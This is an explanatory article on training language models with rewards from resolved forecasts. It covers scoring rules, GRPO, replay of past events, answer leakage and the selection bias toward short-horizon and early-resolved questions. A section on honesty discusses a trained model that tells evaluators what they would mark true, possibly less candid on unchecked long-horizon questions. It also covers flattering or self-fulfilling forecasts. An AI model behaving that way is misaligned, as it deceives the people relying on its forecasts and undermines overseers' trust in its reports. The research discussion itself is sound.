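# Reward delay and the bias toward short-horizon questions when language models are trained on forecasts

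## How a model is trained on its forecasts

A large language model first learns to predict the next word fragment (a token) across a very large body of text. Developers then train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can score an answer immediately by comparing it with a known answer or running the code against tests. Forecast-based training applies the same method to questions about the future. The model assigns a probability to an event, and developers compute its reward from the outcome once it is known.

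A question resolves when its answer becomes known, and its horizon is the time between the forecast and the scheduled resolution. Training schedules can accommodate horizons of days or weeks but mostly not years, so developers train largely on questions that resolve quickly. Short-horizon bias is the over-representation of these questions in training, along with any effects this has on the trained model. It matters because a developer may rely on a model for questions about the next decade after checking it only on questions about the next month.

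### One question, from prompt to score

Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a recipe for the company's model-training service, includes the full text of one question, about how likely Real Madrid is to win a football match against Paris Saint-Germain in July 2025. The prompt contains a time stamp of midday on 8 July, summaries of six reference articles, the condition that counts as YES, and a closing time on the evening of 9 July. It omits the betting price and the result. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, writes about 600 tokens and ends with a number between 0 and 1.

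A question's resolution criteria fix in advance how to decide the answer, including the condition for YES. One line is enough here, but a question about politics needs more. *OpenForecaster*, a write-up of a small forecasting model, gives an example that asks who will become prime minister of Ukraine. The question's criteria name the parliament's official announcement as the authority, set the date at 17 July 2025 and require the person's full name.

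A person or program must then look up what happened. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) use a second language model for this, which reads news from after the forecast date and records whether the event occurred. They discard cases that it cannot settle with confidence. The second model never sees the forecasts, so its mistakes add noise to the rewards, but the forecasting model cannot influence it with a persuasive answer.

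The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, so developers use its negative as the reward. Real Madrid did not win, so a forecast of 0.3 that it would win scores 0.09 and a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.49. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 on any question.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual result. Higher scores are better. The forecast of 0.3 scores −0.36 and the forecast of 0.7 scores −1.20. The two scoring rules differ most on confident mistakes. The Brier score is at most 1, but the log score falls without limit as a forecaster approaches certainty in the wrong answer. Developers therefore clip the probabilities, typically at 0.001 and 0.999,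 so that the log score cannot fall below about −6.9.

### Why the best report is the believed probability

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.7 chance and reports 0.7 will get a Brier score of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 0.9 instead, the two possible scores are 0.01 and 0.81, and her expected score worsens to 0.25. Reporting 0.5 also gives an expected score of 0.25.

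The expected Brier score is (r − q)² + q(1 − q), where q is the believed probability and r is the reported one. The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when r equals q. The second term measures how uncertain the event is and does not depend on r. In the example, where q is 0.7, the expected log score is also better for reporting 0.7 (−0.61) than for reporting 0.9 (−0.76).

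Some plausible scores lack this property. If a developer penalized the distance between forecast and outcome without squaring it, a forecaster who believes an event has a 0.7 probability would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 0.7 but only 0.30 for saying 1. She would do best to claim a certainty she does not have.

Even a proper scoring rule reliably rewards honest forecasts only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun gives the example of a published election forecast that changes how people vote. A model could then earn reward by making self-fulfilling predictions. Clipping a log score at a floor also means it is no longer exactly proper, as *AlphaBet* (2026) notes in its analysis of training rewards for forecasting agents.

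Proper scoring rules share an optimum, but a finite training run stops short of it, and the choice of rule affects where the run ends up. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained one base model under five proper rules and tested each result on 965 fresh questions. The untrained model had an average Brier score of 0.186. Training on the Brier score lowered it to 0.1648, and training on the log score lowered it to 0.1653. The difference between the two is too small to be strong evidence for either rule, since the main comparison used a single run per rule. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the forecasting company Mantic found the Brier score more stable to train on, possibly because its bounded range makes updates less erratic.

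### From scores to an update

A single score says little by itself. If a result surprised everyone, every forecast of it scores badly, and the useful information is which forecasts scored less badly. The standard solution is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, so that it reasons differently and arrives at different numbers. Each answer's reward is then compared with the group's average:

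$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_j$$

Here K is the number of answers, R_i is the reward of answer i, and A_i is its advantage. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. The football recipe draws 32 answers per question, but four invented answers are enough to show the arithmetic.

| Forecast that Real Madrid wins | Reward (negative Brier score) | Advantage (reward minus average of −0.195) |
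|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.04 | +0.155 |
| 0.3 | −0.09 | +0.105 |
| 0.4 | −0.16 | +0.035 |
| 0.7 | −0.49 | −0.295 |

The update applies to every token of an answer, including the reasoning, which nobody has graded. It also depends on luck. The forecast of 0.2 ranks first in this group even if Real Madrid really had an even chance of winning, and if Madrid had won, the same procedure would have favoured 0.7. These errors cancel only over many questions. If events of some kind happen three times in ten, the upward and downward pushes balance at 0.3. *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, a post by a developer who trained such models, compares this to ordinary pretraining, where a good guess at the next word sometimes loses to a typo but the model still learns. The post also warns against very large groups, because with enough samples one answer will be 0% and another 100%, and one of those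 two will always have the top score.

The original form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, to keep updates at a similar size from question to question. This turns out to be harmful when training on forecasts. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.9 and the model samples two answers, 0.9 and 1.0. The answer 1.0 scores better by 0.01 when the event happens and worse by 0.19 when it doesn't. Over ten such questions it gains 0.09 and loses 0.19 on average, so the Brier score favours 0.9, as it should. Dividing by the standard deviation makes each gain as large as the loss, so training favours 1.0, which scores better nine times out of ten.

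*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) derives this bias mathematically, and Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observed it in practice in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. With the division and no other safeguards, 39.3% of their model's forecasts fell below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. One answer gave a probability of exactly zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" twenty times at a press conference. *OpenForecaster* and Mantic both leave the division out.

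With that repair, training improves forecasts of later events. In the football recipe, the reward is one minus the Brier score, and its average on held-out questions rose from 0.800 to 0.829 over 128 updates. Always answering 0.5 would have earned 0.750, and always answering with the training set's frequency of YES would have earned 0.771. *Future-as-Label* reported a larger gain, with training cutting a 32-billion-parameter model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 human-written questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. Human bettors still did better than the models in the 2025 experiments, where prices on the betting market Polymarket had a Brier score of 0.151 and the best trained model had 0.190.

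### Why forecasts look like a route to honesty

People who rate a model's answers can reward only what they can judge. When a model is asked whether a ceasefire will hold, the rater has little to go on except how convincing the answer sounds, so training on the ratings teaches the model to sound convincing. *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* argues that developers know how to train for expert consensus, or for the answer the user will like, but otherwise have no reward for what is "actually true". Using a second model as the rater does not solve the problem. Turtel and colleagues observe in *Future-as-Label* that such a judge re-reads the same information the first model had and can pass on its own biases. Scoring the answer against the outcome adds information that did not exist when the model answered.

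Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use the word "latent" for facts that developers cannot observe and so cannot reward directly. A latent fact can become observable. For example, astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but nobody could check it by eye until September 1846, when Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the place and found the planet about a degree away. A forecasting question also relies on a latent fact becoming observable, but by a specified date.

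Developers hope that a model trained to report its expectations on questions that will be checked will also report them on questions that won't be. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes the related point in its work on lie detection that honesty matters most where people cannot verify an answer themselves. The case for expecting honest reports on unchecked questions is much weaker than the case for expecting them on checked ones. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback during training was correct. A model that says whatever its evaluator would mark as true earns the same reward as an honest one, and the two behave differently only where the evaluator errs. The theorem assumes that training has no built-in preference between equally capable models, and it shows that training can produce a dishonest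 model, but not how likely this is. Such a model might, for example, report candidly on questions due next week and less candidly on questions due in ten years.

### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

Accuracy is how close forecasts are to the outcomes, and the average Brier score measures it. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 70% of the events to which it gives 70% should happen. Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting forecasts into ten bins, comparing the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that occurred, and averaging the gaps. A calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. In the test set of the scoring-rule comparison, 28.5% of questions resolved YES, so a program that answered 0.285 every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score would have been 0.204, worse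 than the untrained model's.

An honest forecaster reports what it expects. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, so Friedl and colleagues use a formal substitute, the probabilities in a model's internal picture of the world. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to that picture. By analogy, a forecast is honest if its stated probability equals the internal one.

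In the comparison by Turtel and colleagues, as in most of this work, the reward depends only on the final probability and the outcome, not on whether the forecast is sincere. Suppose two people each believed Real Madrid had a 0.7 chance of winning, and it lost. The one who reported 0.7 would receive a squared-error penalty of 0.49, while the one who reported 0.3 to please a Parisian audience would receive a penalty of 0.09.

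Flattery of this kind loses over thousands of questions if the forecaster's expectations are good. But a proper score guarantees only that forecasters do best, by their own expectations, when they report the probability they believe. Training follows actual outcomes, which pull the report towards the observed frequency, whatever the model expects. Suppose a model internally puts 0.5 on a class of events of which 27% happen. Reporting 0.5 gives an average squared error of 0.25 and reporting 0.27 gives 0.197, so training will teach the model to say 0.27, either by correcting its expectation or by adding a correction on top of it.

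The published results cannot separate these two possibilities. In the scoring-rule comparison, training on the log score cut calibration error from 0.110 to 0.043. The trained models also gave low probabilities far more often than the untrained one, and 27% of the training questions had resolved YES. These results are good evidence that the forecasts improved, but almost no evidence about whether they are sincere. The problem has a limit, since Friedl and colleagues also prove that honest answers and true answers coincide for an agent with enough capability and information. The proof does not establish how close any present model comes to that condition on a hard political question.

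### A reward that takes two years

The training process described so far assumes that the outcome is known while the model can still be updated. The football question closed 33 hours after the time stamp on its prompt. Another training question, with a forecast date of 15 January 2026, asks whether the United States would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March, a horizon of about six weeks. Horizons in the tariff question's dataset range from 7 to 90 days.

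Suppose a developer asks a model whether a treaty will be in force two years from today. The training loop needs no change. The model samples its answers, the developer stores them, and in two years somebody looks up the result and computes the scores. By then the developer has replaced the model. *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* names GPT-4o as the leading general model for forecasting at one date and Gemini 3.1 Pro two years later, so the reward for a two-year forecast that GPT-4o made at the first date would have arrived when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the leading model.

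The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes the rewards in live forecasting as sparse and delayed. *OpenForecaster* treats even a wait of some weeks as too slow, so it follows the usual practice of training on events that have already resolved but that the model has not read about. For horizons beyond a year, Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) expects no outcomes to train on. Training would then have to rely on human feedback, from raters who can judge only how convincing an answer sounds.

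## Waiting for outcomes or replaying past events

Developers can get outcomes by asking a model open questions and waiting for them to resolve, or by replaying events that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff. An older model has an earlier cutoff, so developers can use it to replay more events. The main published training runs all use replay, which removes the wait but limits forecast horizons to the time between the model's cutoff and the date of training.

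### Waiting for live questions

Waiting is the cleanest method because nobody knows the answer when the model forecasts, so no hint of it can be in the prompt, the search results or the model's parameters. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) call waiting the gold standard for testing a forecaster, but add that such a test can last months or years.

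A model learns over many rounds of feedback, so training can multiply the wait for outcomes. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Polymarket questions with 33 updates. If each update had to wait for 30-day questions to resolve, and the next forecasts had to wait for that update, 33 updates would take 990 days. Asking new questions every day would shorten the run, but each reward would then be for a forecast made by a month-old version of the model.

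Live conditions also cannot be recreated for a model released later, as *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out. A developer who wants to compare two training methods on the same live questions has to run both at the same time.

Live questions are still useful for checking results from replay. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of eleven analyses, reports that Metaculus's top human forecasters still beat individual bots as of May 2026. Most claims that bots match the best humans are based on questions that had already resolved, and according to the review, large live tests have not reliably reproduced that result.

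### Replay and the training window

Suppose a model's training text ends in June 2025, and in June 2026 a developer trains it to forecast. The developer picks a date in between, say 1 October 2025, shows the model news from before that date, and asks whether a bill will pass by 1 January 2026. The answer is already on record, so the reward arrives within seconds even though the forecast horizon is three months.

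Replaying past events works only if the question fits inside the training window, the period between the knowledge cutoff and the date of training. The question must resolve before training, or there is no outcome to score. It must also open after the cutoff, because otherwise the model would already have read about part of what followed, and the true horizon would be shorter than the stated one. In a window of W months, a question with a horizon of h months can therefore open only in the first W − h months.

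A developer also needs to keep some later questions for testing. Ye and colleagues divide a twelve-month period into nine months for training and three for testing, and drop every event that crosses the boundary. The same formula applies to each part separately.

| Horizon | Months of opening dates in a 12-month window | In a 9-month training part | In a 3-month test part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 11 | 8 | 2 |
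| 3 months | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 months | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 months | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 months or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With this split, a developer could train on six-month questions but could not test whether the training had improved six-month forecasts.

Short-horizon questions outnumber long-horizon ones even if the developer has no preference for them, because fewer opening dates leave enough time for a long-horizon question to resolve. Suppose she has a twelve-month window and writes equally many questions for every available opening date at each horizon from 1 to 12 months. Horizons of up to three months will make up 45% of her dataset, and horizons of nine months or more will make up 9%.

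Her long questions will also overlap in time, which makes them less informative. Every nine-month question in a twelve-month window opens in the first three months and resolves in the last three, so all of them span the same six months in the middle. A war or an election in those months could decide many of them at once. Paleka and colleagues describe this problem in tests, where a forecaster can do very well by guessing one big event correctly, such as the 2024 American presidential election. In training, likewise, a model learns much less from a thousand questions that depend on one election than from a thousand unrelated ones.

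### Older models and models of the past

A model with an earlier cutoff has a longer window. Ye and colleagues list a cutoff of February 2026 for GPT-5.6 Sol and June 2024 for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In October 2026, the newer model's window is less than eight months, too short for any one-year question. The older model's window is 28 months, so one-year questions can open at any time in the first 16 months.

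The older model is also a worse forecaster. On 230 test events, with tools for searching dated news, gpt-oss-120b had an average Brier score of 0.699 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.554. These scores add up the squared error on every possible answer, so they run from 0 to 2, and lower is better. Spreading probability evenly over the answers would have scored 0.771, and market prices scored 0.498. Part of the gap between the models is due to format, since 19% of gpt-oss-120b's replies contained no usable forecast and were scored as even guesses. Training the older model may be useful for finding out whether training on long questions works, but less useful to someone who wants the best forecast available today.

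Researchers can also pretrain a new model only on text up to a chosen date. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes models with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. The earliest was trained on 460 billion tokens of text from before 2000. A model with that cutoff has a window of almost 27 years, so even questions that take ten years to resolve could open at any time across nearly 17 years. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) went back much further with TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on a corpus of 54 billion tokens.

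These models need careful checking because a single misdated training document can give them information from after their cutoffs. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) tests its models on American presidential elections held after their cutoffs. The models named none of the five winners, and in three cases they gave the outgoing president, as expected of models with no data on the results. The paper acknowledges that wrong publication dates can still let later text into the training data.

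An easier approach is to tell a modern model to answer as if it were living in an earlier year. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that this produces convincing period text. Fine-tuning a commercial model on about 200 passages from the period brought its style closer to the real thing, but human readers could still tell the difference. The paper calls pretraining on period text the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism. The problem is more serious for forecasting, because a model that has already learned who won an election cannot practise predicting the result.

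The drawback of models built from old text is that they are less capable. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on English-language contexts from 1831 to 1930. Models pretrained only on historical text did best when the test measured the probability they assigned to the right answers, but they could not compete with commercial models when they had to write answers freely. Forecast-based training depends on free writing, because the model reasons in text before it gives a number. These models would make it possible to train on ten-year questions, but it is unclear whether they reason well enough to learn much from the outcomes.

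### What two training runs achieved

*Future-as-Label* is the most fully described example of replay. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions, with forecast dates from 1 July 2024 to 30 January 2025. They generated each question solely from a collection of news frozen at its forecast date. The model answered every question four times and was rewarded with the log score. Training took one pass through the data, with 32 questions per update, for a total of 160 updates.

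They tested the trained model on 500 more generated questions and on the 293 questions from Metaculus. The baselines included the untrained model, the median of seven of its forecasts, and an untrained model from the same family with about seven times as many parameters.

| Brier score | Untrained Qwen3-32B | Median of seven forecasts | Trained Qwen3-32B | Untrained Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
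| 293 Metaculus questions | 0.247 | 0.239 | 0.179 | 0.211 |
| 500 generated questions | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.198 | 0.226 |

Calibration error also fell, from 0.218 to 0.104 on the Metaculus questions and from 0.173 to 0.060 on the generated ones. These gains are large, but the untrained model did hardly better than a constant answer of 0.5. Some of the improvement may come from learning that most events people ask about do not happen. The paper does not give the share of test questions that resolved YES, so readers cannot tell how much. In an early 2025 Metaculus tournament, 18.8% of comparable questions resolved YES. If the same was true of the 293 questions, always answering 0.188 would score 0.153, which is better than the trained model.

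The horizons ranged from days to several weeks, and each update mixed them. Turtel and colleagues present this as a way to study accuracy as uncertainty grows, but they pool all horizons in their results, including in the paper's second version, posted on 14 January 2026. The whole gain could come from questions due within days, so the experiment doesn't measure improvement even at several weeks.

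Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?" and described the run in a guest post that Thinking Machines published in March 2026. Mantic's search agents gathered research on every question in advance. The model read this research and described several scenarios for when the event might happen, each with a weight and a spread of dates. A tool combined the scenarios into one distribution over time and used it to calculate the probability that the event would occur before the deadline.

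The test used the Metaculus baseline score, a version of the log score on which a perfect forecast earns 100 and a forecast of 50% earns 0. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the general models. Always answering 18.8% would have earned 22.3, so the model had learned much more than a base rate. Without the research and scenario tools, training added 3 points instead of 7. The post does not state the questions' horizons.

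Paleka and colleagues hold that in a test on past events, every training question must come before every test question. This run breaks that rule, because its training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025 and its test questions come from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025. Suppose a training question from October 2025 asks whether a minister will survive a vote of no confidence. The question alone shows that the minister was still in office in October, which would help with a test question about whether he would resign by June. Research summaries for later questions may also describe the events of the spring directly. If the model repeats such facts in its reasoning and receives a good reward, training makes it more likely to produce them again.

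Nobody knows how much a model learns this way. A reward carries little information, and each later fact was one of thousands the model saw. But the general models in the comparison had no such exposure, because their cutoffs came before the tournament began, and the margin over Gemini 3 Pro was small. The post includes no check on this. A clean test would either use a tournament from 2026 or drop all training questions that resolved after March 2025, which would leave eight of the seventeen months.

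The companies behind both runs have a commercial interest in the results. Turtel and his co-authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose product page, *Foresight Data*, advertises training sets labelled with real outcomes. Mantic sells forecasts and trained its model on a service that Thinking Machines sells. Outsiders can check some of the work because Lightning Rod released its training data and model weights, and Mantic released its test questions.

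### The main training sets

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, built OpenForesight, the largest open set of real-event questions, to train the OpenForecaster model. The answers are names or places instead of yes or no. When yes and no are equally likely, a guess is right half the time, so bad reasoning often earns a good reward, but it rarely produces the right name.

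| Training set | Size | Dates | Stated horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Future-as-Label* (Turtel and colleagues) | 5,120 questions | Forecasts from July 2024 to January 2025 | Days to several weeks |
| Mantic (Thinking Machines) | About 10,000 questions | August 2024 to December 2025 | Not stated |
| OpenForesight (Chandak and colleagues) | 52,183 questions | Outcomes from January 2024 to April 2025 | News stops one month before resolution |
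| Forecast-Dojo (Ye and colleagues) | 1,338 events, 5,325 forecast dates | June 2025 to February 2026 | Events last at least 8 days |
| Polymarket set (Afifi and colleagues) | 2,113 questions | After the base model's release | 7 to 90 days |

The 2025 experiments by Turtel and colleagues used 100,000 questions, but 90,000 of them were synthetic.

The highest stated upper limit on the horizon in any of these sets is 90 days. Forecast-Dojo could include events lasting almost nine months, but its schedule of forecast dates suggests that most are much shorter. The number of forecast dates for each event is about the square root of its length in days, with a minimum of three and a maximum of ten. The training events average four forecast dates, which corresponds to a length of two or three weeks. Mantic's seventeen months are long enough for questions of a year or more, but the horizons aren't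 public, so outsiders can't tell whether the set contains any.

### How the answer leaks into replay

When a developer replays a past event, the outcome can leak into the question through the web pages, search engines and language models used to build it. Leakage makes a model look better than it is in a test, but it does more damage in training, because the model earns reward for spotting clues that will not exist when the outcome is still unknown. When Chandak and colleagues trained a model on questions without removing these giveaways, it became worse at forecasting.

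The answer to a question can leak through its wording. Chandak and colleagues had a language model write questions from news articles about past events and told it not to reveal the answers. More than 40% of the questions that passed the first checks still did. The researchers had a second model rewrite the passages that revealed the answer, then used a text search to discard any question that still contained it.

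Even a carefully worded question about a past event can reveal its answer, because someone may have thought to ask it only after the event happened. Paleka and colleagues cite a generated question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would ask this in advance, so the question's existence suggests that the answer is YES. On yes-or-no questions from the same source, even weak classifiers reached an accuracy above 80%. Turtel and colleagues avoid this problem by generating questions only from news published before the forecast date, although the model that writes them must also not have been trained on data about later events.

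The forecasting model's own training data can also contain the answer. Developers publish knowledge cutoffs to tell users when a model becomes unreliable, not to guarantee that its training data contains nothing later. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. It responded that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt stated that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The researchers caution that this may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had already discussed a possible visit.

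A model's release date is a safe upper limit on its knowledge cutoff, because its parameters do not change afterwards. *Future-as-Label* does not stay past this limit, since Qwen3's parameters were released in April 2025, after every forecast date in the training set and two months after the test period began. Qwen3's developers never reported a cutoff, and when Chandak and colleagues asked the models for one, they got inconsistent dates, most often October 2023 or June 2024. The model's poor score before forecasting training suggests that it had memorized few outcomes, but the training might have taught it to use memorized information that it had not used before.

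Using only events from after a model's release date shortens the period that can supply training data. When Ye and colleagues applied this restriction in fine-tuning a July 2025 Qwen3 model on a larger model's forecasts, the number of usable training events fell from 1,338 to 1,028.

The answer to one training question can also reveal the answer to another. If a model learns who won an election and is then trained on a question about the primaries, it already has the name of one primary winner. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues object that it teaches the model to forecast only over shorter horizons. If a question opens in January and resolves in June, for example, the model reaches it after updates on outcomes from February to May, so it is trained to forecast only a few weeks ahead.

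In a strictly clean replay, a model that had been trained on an outcome would only make forecasts dated after that outcome. A twelve-month window would then allow twelve successive rounds of one-month questions, but only four of three-month questions and two of six-month questions. The developer would no longer have to wait for the rewards, but she would get the same number of rounds as if she had asked the questions live.

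### Frozen archives and filtered search

Forecasting models do better with news, and in replay the news must come from before the forecast date. Date limits in ordinary search engines are unreliable because publishers update pages without changing the date, and old pages carry new sidebars and comments. Search rankings can also give clues about later events, even when every page has the right date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

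A frozen archive solves much of this problem because a saved copy cannot change after its capture. Chandak et al. and Ye et al. both use CC-News, a collection of monthly snapshots of news sites. The version used by Ye et al. holds 18.8 million English articles from March 2025 to May 2026, and their search tool removes articles dated after the forecast date before ranking the rest.

Archived articles can still leak outcomes. In Ye's version, 59% of articles carry the publisher's publication date, 28% a modification date and 13% the date of capture. Only the capture date guarantees that the archived text existed by that date, since a publisher may have edited an article between publication and capture. A language model also checked the top articles for each event for leaked outcomes and gaps in the evidence. Together these two criteria removed 439 of the 1,777 training events that had passed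 the earlier filters. Chandak's team took the simpler precaution of excluding all news from the month before resolution. This removes useful evidence, but it also makes the task more like forecasting a month or more ahead.

Both teams rank articles with a search model from 2025. Its rankings cannot reflect what happened in 2026, when some of Ye's questions fall, but they may partly reflect what happened in 2024, when many of Chandak's fall. Paleka and colleagues suggest using an older search model or simple word matching, though the results would be worse.

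Archives are also incomplete. CC-News, for example, lacks much of the reporting by Reuters and the Associated Press because both block its crawler. Afifi and colleagues therefore let their model search the live web, with three filters on the results. A blocklist excludes betting sites and their mirrors, a date filter drops late pages and deletes late facts, and Claude Haiku decides whether to keep each remaining result.

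The filters can leave the model with few sources. One question, with a forecast date of 11 June 2026, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of that month. The filters rejected two pages that the model tried to open, and one of its searches returned only one article, from August 2024. The model had to rely mostly on its prior knowledge of Trump's first term. Its answer of 0.20 was based on little news from that spring, but it scored well because no meeting took place.

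On the 265 test questions, the trained model scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, where lower is better. Both did slightly worse than always answering 0.5, which scores 0.25, while the market price scored 0.189. The questions were hard by design, because the dataset includes only those whose market prices still indicated an uncertain outcome, but missing evidence may explain part of the gap between the models and the market price.

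*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) combines the two approaches. Its system reserves half of each list of search results for dated documents from an archive and half for web pages that pass a screening. It does not replace rejected pages, so a strict filter shortens the list, but the model always has some evidence from the archive, which cannot contain the outcome.

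## Which questions have an answer by training time

Even with a clean archive, replay can use only questions that have already resolved. This doesn't skew the answers for a football match, which takes place on a known date whoever wins. But many questions are about whether an event will happen by a deadline. When one of these resolves early, it is usually because the event happened, so keeping only resolved questions skews the data toward events that happened as well as toward short horizons.

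Suppose a developer collects 1,000 questions asking whether various events will happen within five years. Each event that has not yet happened has a 10% chance of happening in the next year. After one year, about 100 questions have resolved YES. The other 900 are still open, because nobody can record a NO until the five years are up. About 41% of the questions will eventually resolve YES, but every answer available after one year is YES, so a forecast of 100% scores best on that data. Waiting three more years would raise the number of resolved questions to about 344, all still YES.

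A real training set also contains short-horizon questions, some resolved YES and others NO, so the model would learn to answer YES when the deadline is far away rather than to every question. This mistake would raise its score on a test set built the same way, so the test would not expose it.

The bias can also be towards NO. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the question had an answer by 2025 can deduce that the answer is NO.

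### Early resolution in existing datasets

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the true probability of each. Until the last deadline passed, the events with known outcomes had happened more often than the forecaster predicted. Training on those outcomes would teach a forecaster with correct probabilities to raise them.

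Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved questions from Metaculus. Only 35 had a scheduled resolution date after August 2024, when the data was collected. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. All 35 had resolved YES because the events had already happened. Including them raised the frequency of YES, for a given forecast, by only 1.47 percentage points because there were so few of them. But a developer who selected only the questions in this dataset with deadlines still in the future would get only YES answers.

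Paleka and colleagues found the same problem in datasets built for testing language models. At least 3.8% of the questions in a set by Halawi and colleagues were about events that had resolved early. At least 10% of the questions in a set by Tao and colleagues were trivial for anyone who knew they had resolved by August 2024.

Whether a selection rule is sound can depend on which date it uses. Ye and colleagues keep a training event only if it started and closed within their nine-month period. This rule is sound if the closing date is the scheduled one. If it is the date on which the market actually ended, a market with a distant deadline is included only if its event happens early. They refer to a "recorded close", which could mean either date.

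Trying to include more long-horizon questions can worsen the bias. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a dataset of Polymarket questions that resolved between 1 January and 8 May 2026, chosen with a preference for longer horizons. If a developer measures the horizon to the original deadline, such a preference favours questions that resolved early.

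### What selection does to the score

A proper scoring rule no longer rewards honest reports if the chance that a question enters the training set depends on its answer. Let q be the probability that the forecaster believes, a the share of eventual YES questions that have resolved by training time, and b the share of eventual NO questions that have resolved. The report with the best expected score is then

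$$r = \frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)b}$$

If a equals b, the best report is q, as it should be. In the example, b is zero after one year, so the best report is 100% whatever the forecaster believes. Even if 5% of the eventual NO questions could be settled in the first year, for example because a bill was withdrawn or a candidate died, the best report would be 77% instead of 41%.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) sets out the general result that multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes the score improper, which it credits to Gneiting and Ranjan. The paper focuses on forecasters whom the public judges only after extreme events, and who therefore do best by overpredicting disasters.

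### Selecting by the scheduled date

The simplest remedy is to include a question only if its scheduled date has passed, even if the answer came earlier. In Paleka and colleagues' version of the rule, every possible resolution must be checkable at the time of evaluation. A question about whether a civil war will begin before 2036 fails this test even if the war has already begun.

The rule would have excluded 35 of Lehmann's 2,018 Metaculus questions. In the five-year example, it excludes all 1,000 of the developer's questions until the five years have passed. It corrects the answers but doesn't fix the shortage of long-horizon questions, which follows from the length of the training window. Such questions are scarce even in research on human forecasters. *exploring metaculus community predictions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted only eight Metaculus questions whose forecasts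 could be scored five years before resolution.

A developer can keep some of the early answers by weighting them. Suppose she writes 1,200 questions at an even rate over twelve months, each with a six-month deadline, and 30% of the events happen, evenly spread over the six months. At the end of the year she has 270 YES answers and 420 NO answers, a YES rate of 39%. She then weights each answer by one divided by the chance that a question with that answer and delay would have resolved by then. Only questions from the first half of the year can have resolved NO, so each NO counts double. A YES that took one month to arrive could come from a question opened in any of the first eleven months, so it counts 12/11, or about 1.09 times. The weighted totals are 360 YES and 840 NO, which restores the true rate of 30%.

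Weighting keeps only 90 more questions than the simpler rule of selecting by scheduled date, which would have left 180 YES answers and the same 420 NO answers. Weighting also fails in the five-year example, where there are no NO answers to weight.

### Learning from questions that are still open

The 900 open questions in the five-year example do contain information, since each records a year in which the event did not happen. Statisticians call such observations censored and analyze them with survival analysis, a set of methods for studying the time until an event. Medical researchers use these methods when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They know only that those patients survived at least until then.

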